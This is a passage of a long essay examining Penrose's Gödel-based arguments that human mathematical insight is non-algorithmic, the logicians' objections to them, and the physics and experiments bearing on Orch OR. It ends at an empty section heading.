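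Penrose also tried to construct a sound system out of fallible reasoners. McDermott restates this attempt with the mathematical community in place of the robots. Mathematicians get 500 years to decide whether some program halts. If they answer, they get another 500 years to look for a mistake, and the answer counts as established only if they find none. Longer questions get more time, and we suppose that no wrong answer is ever established. One can then write a program that runs this procedure for all questions up to some length, and halts if the procedure establishes that the program never halts on its own text. The program can be short enough for this question to fall within the length limit, because the limit appears in it only as a number. By the same reasoning as with C_k(k), the program never halts on its own text, and the procedure never establishes this.

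McDermott calls the argument ingenious and accepts it. But using it to learn something the mathematicians had missed would require simulating all of them and much of their surroundings in a program, and knowing that no error survived the 1,000 years. Penrose complained that McDermott had wandered from the point, and that anyone whose objection relies on errors must explain what "conspiracy" stops every computational procedure from removing them. No conspiracy is needed, because a procedure might remove every error without anyone being able to establish that it had. In that case, nobody is entitled to conclude that the missing statement is true.

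### A program that nobody can survey

Benacerraf gave this thought an exact form. Take a person who proves only truths, and a machine W. He showed that the following cannot all hold:

- The person can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that everything W proves is something the person can prove too.
- W can prove everything the person can.

Suppose they all held. The person can argue that whatever they prove is true, so W, which proves only what the person can prove, is consistent. Knowing W's program, the person can write its consistency as a statement of arithmetic and prove it. Then W can prove it too, so by Gödel's second theorem W is inconsistent. But the person can prove everything W proves, so the person is also inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

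Lucas concludes that no machine can prove everything a person can. Benacerraf points out that the contradiction Lucas derives gives no more reason to reject the assumption that some machine can than to reject the argument's other assumptions. A person might be a machine with a very complicated program, and might even have the program's text without being able to show that it proves only what they can prove. He adds that beating every machine an opponent puts forward would not prove Lucas's conclusion, since the opponent is only human and can probably design only fairly simple machines. Putnam made a similar objection to Penrose, saying that he had concentrated on programs simple enough to understand completely and programs too long to write down, and had overlooked those in between.

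A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, set by training. To produce an answer, the computer multiplies and adds these numbers and does a few other simple operations. It is easy to build a version of Penrose's A from such a model. Let A(q, n) put to the model the question whether C_q(n) ever halts, and let A halt only if the model's answer is "never". Finding k is routine, and if the model is never wrong about such questions, C_k(k) never halts. But nobody can discover by reading the file of numbers that the model is never wrong. Lucas replied to Benacerraf that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the Gödel sentence of a very complicated machine. Here he could find the sentence without help, but he would still need a reason to believe it.

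Penrose's answer for trained systems is that engineers know the methods that produced them. This is true, since anyone with the training code, the data and the random numbers could in principle reproduce such a model exactly. But his argument also requires people to know that the methods yield only true conclusions. An engineer could specify precisely everything a trained system would ever assert with confidence and still not know whether any of it was false. In *Shadows* the robots themselves provide the assurance that their conclusions are true, by trusting their own starred claims. McDermott thought that the robot MJC, instead of going mad, should have concluded that it must very occasionally make mistakes.

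In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply the idea of a knowably sound algorithm to AI systems. They prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. In their terms, a system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

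The simplest version of the proof follows Turing's proof about halting. A program runs the system on the question of whether that same program always halts. It loops forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. An accurate system therefore never answers yes, and the program always stops. People who trust the system can prove that the program always stops, but the system can't give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan obtain similar results for planning, for finding routes through a network, and for systems that give probabilities. For any system that always finishes its work and whose stated probabilities are right to within 0.25, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

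They write that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system, and the theorem doesn't do so. The people in the proof succeed because they are allowed to assume that the system is accurate. If it isn't, their conclusion may be false. A system that reasons about programs could itself prove that *if* it is accurate, then the program always stops. Peano arithmetic was in the same position with H. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that is sometimes wrong, as human mathematicians are. It is a clear modern statement of the part of Penrose's argument that his critics already accepted.

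People may also have blind spots. C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which other people can assert without difficulty. Penrose objects that such sentences resemble the paradox "This sentence is false" and misrepresent his argument, which is about definite computations. His objection to the wording is fair, but it leaves open whether some definite computation runs forever without any human ever being able to show that it does.

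### Adding the missing statement

If a person can go from F to the conclusion that F is consistent, a machine can do it too, and can keep doing it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, makes this reply through an imaginary debate in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995). One speaker says that a human can always construct a true sentence that the robot's axioms do not prove. The other answers that a program constructs the sentence, so the robot can run that program and add the result to its axioms. Penrose called it cheating to change A halfway through the argument. But a machine instructed from the start to keep adding such sentences has not changed, and the debate depends on how far it can get.

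If F₀ is Peano arithmetic, adding the statement that F₀ is consistent gives F₁, adding the statement that F₁ is consistent gives F₂, and so on. A program can list the axioms of all these systems together. The combined system has its own Gödel sentence, and adding that gives another system. Mathematicians number these stages with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The stage that combines all the finite ones is ω, the next is ω + 1, and much later come ω × 2 and ω². Any fixed program for adding consistency statements has some limit, and the system it generates cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. McCarthy's first speaker says that a human could in principle work out the limit by inspecting the program.

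The second speaker answers that a person or a machine can get past the finite stages only with a finite recipe that generates the earlier ones, and that somebody has to establish that the recipe describes an ordinal. Different recipes for the same ordinal can also produce different systems.

Turing studied these sequences in 1939 under the name of ordinal logics. He proved that for every true statement that a program never halts, some recipe makes the statement provable at stage ω + 1. This doesn't give us a way to settle Goldbach's conjecture, even though the construction can be applied to it. Let P be the program that searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes. We can write a recipe for stage ω that brings in the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as P keeps running, but brings in stage ω + 1 itself if P ever halts. The system at stage ω + 1 has the axiom that stage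 ω is consistent. If P halted, stage ω would contain that axiom and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make it inconsistent. The axiom rules this out, so the system at stage ω + 1 proves that P never halts, and therefore that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The proof gives no reason to believe the conjecture. The recipe describes a genuine ordinal only if P never halts, so a person can't know that it does without already knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. The same construction for a false conjecture would produce an inconsistent system, which proves every statement, including the conjecture. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes Turing's technique as encoding the truth of statements into the way one presents the ordinals.

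Turing had hoped to reach more complicated statements, such as the one that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Feferman proved in 1962 that adding consistency statements does not reach all true statements of that kind. He then used a stronger addition, uniform reflection. For each property, this adds an axiom that any number the system proves to have the property does have it. Repeating this proves every true statement of arithmetic, if one chooses the right recipes. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Feferman's proof, like Turing's, depends on non-standard definitions of the axioms. Feferman also showed that there is a single path through the ordinals, with one recipe for each ordinal, that leads to all the truths of arithmetic. But no formula of arithmetic defines such a path, even with "there is a set of numbers such that" added at the front.

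So a defender of machines cannot use these theorems to show that some program would reach every truth, because no program accepts all the good recipes and none of the bad ones. Penrose makes this point in *Shadows*, and Feferman agreed with it, though he corrected Penrose's account of who had proved what. But Penrose would need people to recognise good recipes without any limit. When a recipe has an open problem built into it, people can tell that the recipe is good only by solving the problem.

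In his 1996 reply, Penrose relied mainly on the step from guaranteeing a system to guaranteeing its Gödel sentence. A program can perform that step for any system it is given. Judging whether a system deserves the guarantee is harder to program. McCarthy observed that mathematicians make such judgements by weighing informal reasons that they might later withdraw, as they did in accepting the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections of sets. He thought Penrose allowed himself this kind of reasoning while denying it to programs.

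### Checking proofs

Tony Dodd argued that Penrose's assumptions would also imply that no machine could check proofs. This might follow in the following way. Suppose a program could tell whether any string of symbols was a proof that mathematicians would be right to accept. A second program could run this checker on every string in turn and so print exactly the statements that mathematicians could ever prove. Penrose holds that no algorithm can do this, even for statements that a given computation never halts, so the checker would have to be impossible too. Yet checking seems to be the part of mathematics that needs the least insight, and Penrose himself says that each step of a proof should come down to something simple and obvious.

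Proof checkers such as Lean do not refute Penrose. Lean checks proofs against fixed rules, and if someone argued from trust in those rules to Lean's own Gödel sentence, Lean would not accept the argument unless the user added a new axiom. In answering McDermott, Penrose said that a guarantee has to cover the soundness of the rules as well as their correct application. On his view, a machine can check proofs in any one system, but no single checker can cover every proof that people could ever come to accept.

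This answer limits the argument to cases where people go beyond the axioms they started with. Once mathematicians have settled on their axioms, a program can in principle find every theorem that follows from them by listing all the proofs. Feferman notes that working mathematicians do nothing of the kind, and that the search would be ridiculous as a picture of how they think. But the logical argument cannot rule out a machine that does the same work in a cleverer way. By Feferman's account, most everyday mathematics fits inside systems much weaker than set theory, so the argument would not apply to it.

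## Does Penrose's second argument escape the objections?

Most of the objections so far concern how mathematicians could know that the algorithm F is sound. Late in the third chapter of *Shadows*, Penrose gives an argument that does not require them to learn this by examining F. It is the same reasoning that drives the robot MJC mad. In 1996 he called it the book's central new argument and was puzzled that only Chalmers, among his nine critics, had discussed it in detail.

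### "I am F"

Suppose that somebody hands an idealised mathematician a formal system F. "I am F" is Penrose's shorthand for the claim that F captures every method of mathematical proof that is in principle open to human beings. The mathematician does not know whether this is true, but can work out what would follow if it were:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because my methods of proof are sound.
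2. If I am F, then adding the statement "I am F" to F adds only a truth. So the larger system, F′, is sound too.
3. So if I am F, then G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can, so F proves this conditional.
5. F′ contains both F and the statement "I am F". Putting that statement together with the conditional, F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

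Nothing in the steps depends on which system F is, so Penrose concludes that no formal system captures human methods of proof.

The argument needs F′. If the mathematician reasoned about F alone, they could conclude only "if I am F, then G(F) is true". F can prove that conditional without proving G(F), because F does not contain the statement "I am F". F′ does contain it, so F′ can drop the condition and prove its own Gödel sentence.

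Mathematicians do not need to examine F in this argument, because they suppose that it matches their own methods, which they already trust. The argument therefore also applies to Putnam's in-between programs, which are too complicated to understand completely.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. His summary started from "I know that I am F", which supports only the conclusion that people could never know which formal system they are. Even that would matter, because no research on the brain could then establish which system they are. Penrose replied that he needs only the supposition "I am F". If he is right, people are not any formal system they could write down, whether or not they suspect that they are that system.

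### A contradiction that needs no computer

Chalmers came to think that the trouble lies in step 1, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. He credits the computer scientist Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, with the central idea, which adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb. Take any reasoner, human or not, who can do Peano arithmetic, and make three assumptions:

- Whenever the reasoner can assert a statement with certainty, the reasoner can also assert "I believe this statement", and knows this.
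- The reasoner knows that anyone who believes A, and believes that A implies C, will believe C.
- The reasoner asserts with certainty "I am consistent".

Gödel's technique for constructing self-referential statements gives a statement N that is equivalent to "I do not believe N". The reasoner can now argue, "If I believed N, I would believe that I believed it. I would also believe that I did not believe it, since that is equivalent to N, so my beliefs would contradict each other. But I am consistent, so I do not believe N." This conclusion is equivalent to N, so the reasoner now believes N and knows that it does, which makes its beliefs contradictory.

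No step of the derivation refers to algorithms, so a being whose thought was entirely non-algorithmic would reach the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejects the wrong assumption, and that the contradiction should lead us to give up the mathematician's certainty of being sound rather than the supposition that the mathematician is F. He suggests that people may be sound but unable to know it beyond all doubt.

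### The oracle that trusts itself

Penrose thought this way out was unlikely, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. In his view, the paradox arises only because Chalmers and McCullough let the reasoner hold beliefs on any subject. He limited the relevant beliefs to statements that a particular computation never halts, and gave an example of a reasoner that can trust itself without paradox under this restriction.

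The example is an oracle, which Penrose calls B, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a computation halts. B asserts a never-halts statement exactly when the statement is true. In its "internal musings" B may reflect on other things, including the fact that it asserts only truths. The statement N for B is about what B believes. It is not a never-halts statement, so B never has to assert or deny it. Penrose compares this restriction on B's assertions to one that mathematicians accept in set theory, where they can reason about sets, and sets of sets, but run into Russell's paradox if they reason about the set of all sets.

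The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction. But B is not an algorithm, as Penrose himself says, and the restriction does not protect algorithms. Consider a program that prints never-halts statements and has access to its own text. The claim that a search through everything it prints will never find a falsehood is itself a never-halts statement. If the program can carry out basic arithmetic and prints this claim about itself, then by Gödel's second theorem some of the statements it prints are false.

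Penrose would welcome this, because he concludes that reasoners who can rightly be certain of themselves are not computers. But he still needs a reason to think that humans are such reasoners. Someone who believes that minds are computers can say that mathematicians have good but not perfect grounds for trusting their methods, and the oracle gives no reason to think otherwise.

The restriction also causes a problem for step 4. The conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true" is partly about a mathematician, so it is not a never-halts statement. If only never-halts statements count, F can match the mathematician perfectly without proving this conditional, and no contradiction arises. The version in *Shadows* is more careful. Its counterpart of F′ is a list of the never-halts statements that the robots would assert with complete confidence on the hypothesis that the mechanisms M had produced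 the robots. The Gödel sentence of that list is a never-halts statement, so it is eligible for the list. But the robots can put it there only if they are certain that, if the hypothesis is true, so is everything they assert on the basis of it, which is the assumption in step 1 again.

### Principles that cannot all be true

Logicians have since tried to write the argument out in full, stating every assumption about truth and proof. Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), found that it seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply without restriction, even to statements about truth and knowability themselves. He argued that the premises are inconsistent with such notions in place, and he challenged opponents of mechanism to find a sound argument that doesn't use them.

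Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, went through the reasoning line by line and found that it rests on two principles about what an idealised mathematician can prove:

- Whatever the mathematician can prove is true.
- If we have established something, then the mathematician can prove it.

Step 1 uses the first of these, and step 4 uses the second. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that the two cannot both hold for all statements, although each sounds harmless. Let D be a statement equivalent to "the mathematician cannot prove D". If the mathematician could prove D, then D would be true, so the mathematician could not prove it. Therefore the mathematician cannot prove D. Since this is what D says, we have just established D, so by the second principle the mathematician can prove D, which is a contradiction.

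Inconsistent premises imply both that the mind is a machine and that it is not, so a defender of Penrose has to restrict the principles somehow. Applying them only to statements of arithmetic would exclude D, and is close to what Penrose proposed in 1996. But Stern points out that this restriction breaks the argument in two places. The step from the soundness of F to the soundness of F′ fails because "I am F" is not a statement of arithmetic, and so does the step from the conditional about G(F′) to the claim that the mathematician can prove it.

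Stern also tried stating the principles with an explicit notion of truth. This version assumes that a statement implies its own truth, and that whatever follows from truths by a basic rule of logic is true. These assumptions are also inconsistent when combined with the requirement that truth behave normally in arithmetic. Stern calls the new argument "simply incoherent".

### Machines that do not know which machine they are

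The inconsistency raises the question of what follows from consistent principles. Koellner (2018) answers it for the earlier arguments in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, using a system called EAT, which builds on the logician William Reinhardt's work in the 1980s. EAT extends Peano arithmetic with a notion of truth and some axioms about an idealised mathematician. Under these axioms, the mathematician can prove every truth of pure logic and anything that follows from what they have already proved. Everything they prove is true, and if they can prove something, they can prove that it is provable. They can also prove the axioms themselves, including each claim of the form "if I can prove this, it is true".

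These assumptions are very generous, because most truths of logic are too long for anyone to read, with more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants the assumptions to give Penrose's side every advantage. In EAT's grammar, a statement cannot refer to its own provability, which rules out paradoxes like D.

Gödel concluded that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, and this is a theorem of EAT. Three further results concern the idea that the mathematician is a machine, meaning that some machine proves exactly the statements the mathematician does.

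| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| The mathematician is some machine | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mathematician can prove "I am some machine" | Yes (Timothy Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the mathematician can prove "I am that machine" | No (Reinhardt) |

EAT therefore leaves open the possibility that a reasoner could trust its own proofs, be a machine, and know that it is one, as long as it could not know which machine it is. This bears on Chalmers's diagnosis as well as Penrose's. Certainty about one's own soundness does not lead to a contradiction in EAT, where N cannot be stated. A contradiction arises when that certainty is combined with unrestricted self-reference or with knowledge of one's own program.

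Koellner adds that Penrose's second argument cannot be expressed in EAT, because it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Gödel expected that resolving the paradoxes these notions create would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine, and Penrose's second argument might have been that proof.

### The argument inside a theory of truth

Koellner tested this in a sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018). His system, DTK, extends a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. DTK separates determinate statements, which are true or false, from indeterminate ones, such as the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Every statement of arithmetic is determinate. DTK allows the step from a statement to the claim that it is true, or that the mathematician can prove it, only if the statement is determinate.

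Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there because it makes both of these moves with indeterminate statements. Koellner also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the conclusion. Adding stronger principles about what the mathematician can prove does not change this result.

Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, tried to save a weaker version of the argument. They argue that if "I am F" is read as a claim about arithmetic only, it becomes determinate and both moves are legitimate. The conclusion is then only that if some formal system matches the human mind in arithmetic, people can know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Penrose's own conditional, "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", is such a truth. But Penrose's case concerns never-halts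 statements, which belong to arithmetic, where the machine may equal the mind.

In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), the same two philosophers stress that being different from a machine does not make the mind superior to it. Their result even allows for a machine that proves arithmetical statements no human could ever establish, though they show that no human could then know the machine was consistent.

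A proof that the mind is not a machine does succeed in one theory of truth, KF, which Maudlin, the philosopher who reviewed *Shadows*, has defended. Stern (2018) gives the proof in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine*. It starts from the liar sentence. Classical logic proves "either the liar sentence holds or it does not", so every machine that uses classical logic proves it. Suppose the mathematician is such a machine and proves only truths. Then the either-or statement is true, and in KF one of its halves must be true. Each half leads to a contradiction, so the mathematician is not such a machine.

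This does not seem to support Penrose. The proof does not use Gödel's theorem or any fact about mathematical insight, and it depends on how one treats a single paradoxical sentence. KF also proves some sentences that it also proves are not true, and although it proves that the mind is not a machine, it cannot prove that this conclusion is *true*. Stern himself thinks that the proof exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

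### What logicians make of it now

Per Lindström (2006), in *Remarks on Penrose's "New Argument"*, wrote that people commonly agree that Penrose's second argument is inconclusive, but that it is less clear exactly why. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reports that logicians still mostly reject both Lucas's argument and Penrose's, but explain the failure in two ways. Some say that people might be consistent machines without being able to know it, and others that people might be inconsistent machines. Krajewski admits that a supporter of the arguments could exploit this disagreement, since the two explanations start from opposite assumptions, but he answers that the arguments fail whether people are consistent or not.

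*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) gives a reason to suspect a mistake in the argument. Penrose's method takes the description of any formal system and returns a sentence that the system cannot prove. That method is itself an algorithm, yet the argument is supposed to show that a mathematician who uses it is doing something no algorithm can do. This does not by itself refute Penrose, because he locates the non-algorithmic part in seeing that the sentence is true, not in writing it down. But it does show that a computer could go through all five steps with its own program in place of F and, if it were as sure of itself as step 1 requires, would wrongly conclude that it was not a computer.

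The survey *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) rates Penrose's second argument as the most sophisticated and promising Gödelian argument that the mind is not a machine. It also notes that logicians have many theories of truth that allow self-reference and no consensus on which is best. Koellner's results are about one of them. He doubts that the argument would fare better in any other plausible theory, though nobody has found a way to prove something about all possible theories of truth at once. To revive the argument, a defender would have to produce a theory in which it is valid, and give reasons for believing that theory other than that it supports Penrose's conclusion.

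## Could a brain do something that no algorithm can?

If Penrose's argument succeeded, mathematicians' brains would have to do something that no computer could reproduce. Penrose thinks that science can explain the mind, so he needs a law of physics that would make this possible. Since no known law seems to, he proposes a new one and a place in the brain where it might act.

### Fixed laws that no program can follow

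Penrose invented a toy universe to show that a universe can have exact laws and no element of chance and still be impossible for a computer to simulate. Its laws depend on polyominoes, which are shapes made of equal squares joined edge to edge. Any finite set of polyominoes, with unlimited copies of each, either can or can't cover the whole plane without gaps or overlaps.

In a simplified version of Penrose's universe, a mechanical rule numbers all the finite sets of polyominoes, and the only object is a dot on a line. At the nth tick of the clock, the dot moves one step to the right if set n can cover the plane, and one step to the left if it can't. Everything that happens in this universe is fixed in advance. But a program that could predict the dot's position at every tick could also determine which sets cover the plane, by comparing successive positions, and no algorithm can do that.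 *Tiling with Three Polygons is Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm solves the general tiling problem, even when each set contains only three polygons.

If a set of shapes can't cover the plane, there is some finite square it can't cover, and a program can find that square by trying every arrangement on larger and larger squares. So "this set covers the plane" is a never-halts statement. The program could also look for a block of shapes that repeats forever, which would prove that the set does cover the plane. The two searches together would settle every case if every set that covers the plane could do so in a repeating pattern, but some sets can't. The best-known example is a pair of rhombuses that Penrose discovered in the 1970s. When they are fitted together by his rules, they cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat.

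Prospect's *Fearful symmetry* (2013) reports a talk in which Penrose said that nobody could use the rules of such a universe to predict what will happen until it happens. This is a little too strong, since many individual ticks are easy to predict. However, no single method works for all of them. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), Penrose described a similar universe that changes according to whether equations have whole-number solutions, and said he was not suggesting the real world works this way. Still, a creature that could watch the dot would learn things that no program could work out, which is roughly what Penrose thinks a brain gains from physics.

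### Are the known laws computable?

In 2012 Penrose accepted that the equations of classical and quantum physics seem essentially computable. They involve continuous quantities, which a computer can approximate more closely by using more digits. He had some doubts about chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny errors grow until the simulation no longer matches the real system. Even then, the simulation shows weather that could have happened. A simulated brain that diverged from the original in this way would still be a possible brain, and presumably as good at mathematics.

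Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, discuss several possible exceptions to the computability of physics. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the three-dimensional wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into a non-computable result, though nobody knows whether the required starting conditions can occur in nature. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell, from the forces between neighbouring atoms, whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their result applies to lattices of unlimited size, and a computer can still simulate any finite piece of one. Some solutions of Einstein's equations allow a computer to run for ever while an observer waits only an hour, so the observer could learn whether any program halts. Such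 a machine would involve a rotating black hole, and it is doubtful whether anyone could build one. Copeland and colleagues consider the computability of physics an open empirical question and know of no evidence against it.

Quantum computers don't help Penrose, as he says himself, because an ordinary computer can simulate one by tracking every combination of its states. The number of quantities to track doubles with each additional quantum bit, so the simulation soon becomes impractically slow, but a Turing machine has unlimited time. Randomness doesn't help either. A computer that can toss coins still can't solve the halting problem reliably, and mathematicians who decided what to believe by tossing coins would disagree with one another.

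### Gravity and the collapse of quantum states

Penrose looks for the new law in a gap in quantum theory. The Schrödinger equation describes how a quantum system changes smoothly when left alone, and it allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two different places. When physicists measure the particle's position, they find it in only one place. To account for this, they use a second rule, under which the superposition collapses to one of its states at random, with probabilities given by the theory. The two rules conflict, and physicists disagree about how to reconcile them. Some think every outcome happens, each in a different branch of the universe. Penrose thinks collapse is a physical event that gravity causes, whether or not anyone makes a measurement. He calls this objective reduction.

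In general relativity, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places would involve two different curvatures. Penrose argues that such a combination is unstable and lasts for a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. E_G increases with the object's mass and, up to a point, with the distance between the two places. For a water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, in two well-separated places, the formula gives a collapse time of about a tenth of a second. A droplet with ten times that radius would collapse in about a millionth of a second, and one with a tenth of the radius would last for hours.

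Everything in this formula is computable. Maudlin took Penrose to be proposing that collapses happen at random times, and asked how that could help mathematicians. If their conclusions depended on the timing, they would disagree with one another, and if their conclusions didn't depend on it, the timing would be irrelevant. Penrose replied in 1996 that he had meant the non-computable part to lie in *which* of the superposed states results from the collapse, which standard quantum theory leaves to chance. He admitted that his book was not specific about this.

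Penrose has no equation for that choice. In the closest existing models, developed by Lajos Diósi, GianCarlo Ghirardi and others, it is random. Penrose called his reasons from physics for expecting the choice to be non-computable "admittedly far from conclusive", and in 2012 he wrote that the basic reason was Gödel's theorem. His objections to standard quantum theory may be good, and they support a theory of collapse, but they don't support the claim that collapse is non-computable.

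The Gödel argument also makes the law hard to find. If brains could use a law like the toy universe's to settle every statement that a program never halts, mathematicians who knew and trusted that law could apply the same diagonal reasoning to machines equipped with it, and so establish truths those machines could not. Penrose accepts this, and concludes that the missing theory must also go beyond machines that can solve the halting problem, and beyond the stronger machines that can solve the halting problem for those. In 2012 he said it was hard to imagine how a physical theory could include this ability to "stand back" from any given structure. A critic could reasonably take this regress as a sign that the argument would rule out any definite law, computable or not.

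### Microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that the new law might act in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres across that help give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transporting material. They consist of a protein called tubulin, and Hameroff proposed that each tubulin molecule can switch between two states, like a bit in a computer. In the theory that he and Penrose developed, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a superposition together. When E_G is large enough, they collapse at the same moment across thousands of neurons. The states they collapse into then alter the strengths of the connections between neurons, and each collapse is, in the theory, a moment of consciousness. If collapses happened 40 times a second, a common rhythm in the brain, each superposition would have to last about 25 milliseconds.

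Penrose preferred microtubules to nerve signals because signals are so large, and disturb so much of their surroundings, that any superposition would vanish almost at once. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected in 1995 that patients with gout take colchicine, a drug that breaks microtubules down, and remain conscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules in neurons resist it. They added that animals given the drug directly in the brain develop a kind of dementia. The dementia shows that microtubules matter to thinking, which few biologists would deny, but it gives no reason to believe they use quantum effects.

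The main physical objection is decoherence, the destruction of a superposition by contact with its surroundings. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, with microtubules at the longer end. Brain processes take thousandths or tenths of a second, at least ten billion times as long. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a disturbance travelling along the tube when he should have modelled proteins in two shapes at once. Their corrections to his calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short for collapses 40 times a second. They relied on energy from the cell's metabolism and on ordered water around the tubes to make up the difference. In 2012 Penrose conceded that the coherence he needs is "enormously far beyond" what standard calculations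 on simplified models of cells would lead anyone to expect, but said that real cells are far more sophisticated.

### What experiments have found

Some experiments test whether gravity causes collapse. In Diósi's version of the idea, collapse jostles charged particles and makes them give off faint radiation. A team including Diósi looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. In 2021 the team reported no signal that needed collapse to explain it, which ruled out the simplest form of his model, the one with no adjustable parameter. Penrose has not specified a mechanism in the same detail, so the result is less direct evidence against his proposal.

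Others have looked for quantum effects in microtubules. In 2023 Aarat Kalra, Gregory Scholes and colleagues at Princeton used light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, and measured how quickly its glow faded as they added a quenching substance. From this they calculated that the energy spread 6.6 nanometres through the microtubule, further than the standard theory of energy transfer could explain. They also calculated that two anaesthetics reduced the distance. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, and the glow fades in billionths of a second.

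In 2024 another team modelled networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubules and predicted superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. Majed Chergui's group then found that tubulin assembled into larger structures re-emitted a greater share of the ultraviolet light it absorbed, as the model predicted. This superradiance is a quantum effect in a warm biological material, which is a reason not to dismiss all such effects outright. In 1996 Penrose had considered an earlier proposal for superradiance in microtubules and thought it might not be enough, because his theory needs a different kind of superposition.

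An experiment on rats, also published in 2024, bore more directly on consciousness. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then had them breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a loss that researchers use as a sign of unconsciousness. The delay would be expected if isoflurane worked partly by acting on microtubules, but the experiment measured no quantum state, so it doesn't show whether their role is quantum or entirely classical.

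None of these experiments detected a superposition of tubulin states that lasted for milliseconds or extended from one neuron to another. If a future experiment did, the result would remove the decoherence objection and make Orch OR a much more serious theory of the brain. It still would not show that the brain does anything non-computable, because a Turing machine can simulate every process that standard quantum theory describes.

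Even observing the collapses themselves would not show that the law behind them is non-computable. The chosen states might depart from the probabilities of quantum theory, but any finite list of results is also the output of some program. Penrose makes a similar point about determinism, which no experiment can observe directly either. Physicists call Newton's theory deterministic because they can prove this from its equations, and they trust the equations because their other predictions succeed. He thinks the non-computability of nature will have to be inferred in the same way, from a well-tested theory. No one has written down such a theory yet, so the claim cannot yet be tested.

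### From Gödel's theorem to the brain

Without a theory or an experiment to support it, the case for non-computable physics depends on Gödel's theorem. Stapp points out that the theorem is about what follows from rules that mathematicians know. People can never know the rules that govern a brain's atoms in the way that they know the axioms of arithmetic. A program that simulated those atoms would perform an enormous number of finite sums without needing any concept of infinity, yet its output could include sentences about all the whole numbers.

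Maudlin argues that planets obey computable laws without following an algorithm, and he makes the same point about brains with an imaginary program, P, that simulates every particle in Penrose's brain. P converts a question about a Turing machine into simulated signals in the hearing nerves, then computes how the particles behave. If the simulated Penrose announces that he is unassailably convinced the machine never halts, P prints "does not halt". Because P is an algorithm that outputs verdicts on never-halts statements, it has a Gödel sentence. But Penrose could assert that sentence only if he knew that P's verdicts were sound, and P is too long for him to read in his lifetime. He might infer that P was sound because it copied his brain and he trusted himself, but that inference would rest on evidence about physics, not on a mathematical proof. Gödel's theorem therefore does not rule P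 out.

Maudlin argues that it wouldn't help Penrose to say that somebody with a larger brain could examine P and prove it sound. If Penrose's own brain were enlarged until it could do so, P would no longer describe it, and the enlarged brain couldn't examine the program that did and prove it sound. Consulting colleagues wouldn't help either, because a simulation of Penrose in conversation would have to include their brains too.

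In *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, Savelyev (2018) argues from a weaker assumption than Penrose's that some physical processes in the brain are not computable. He works directly with Turing machines instead of Gödel's theorem, and assumes only that a human subject is sound in one restricted role within a specified experiment. Someone who thinks that brains are computable can still reject that assumption.

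## Can an algorithm learn the output of a non-algorithmic process?

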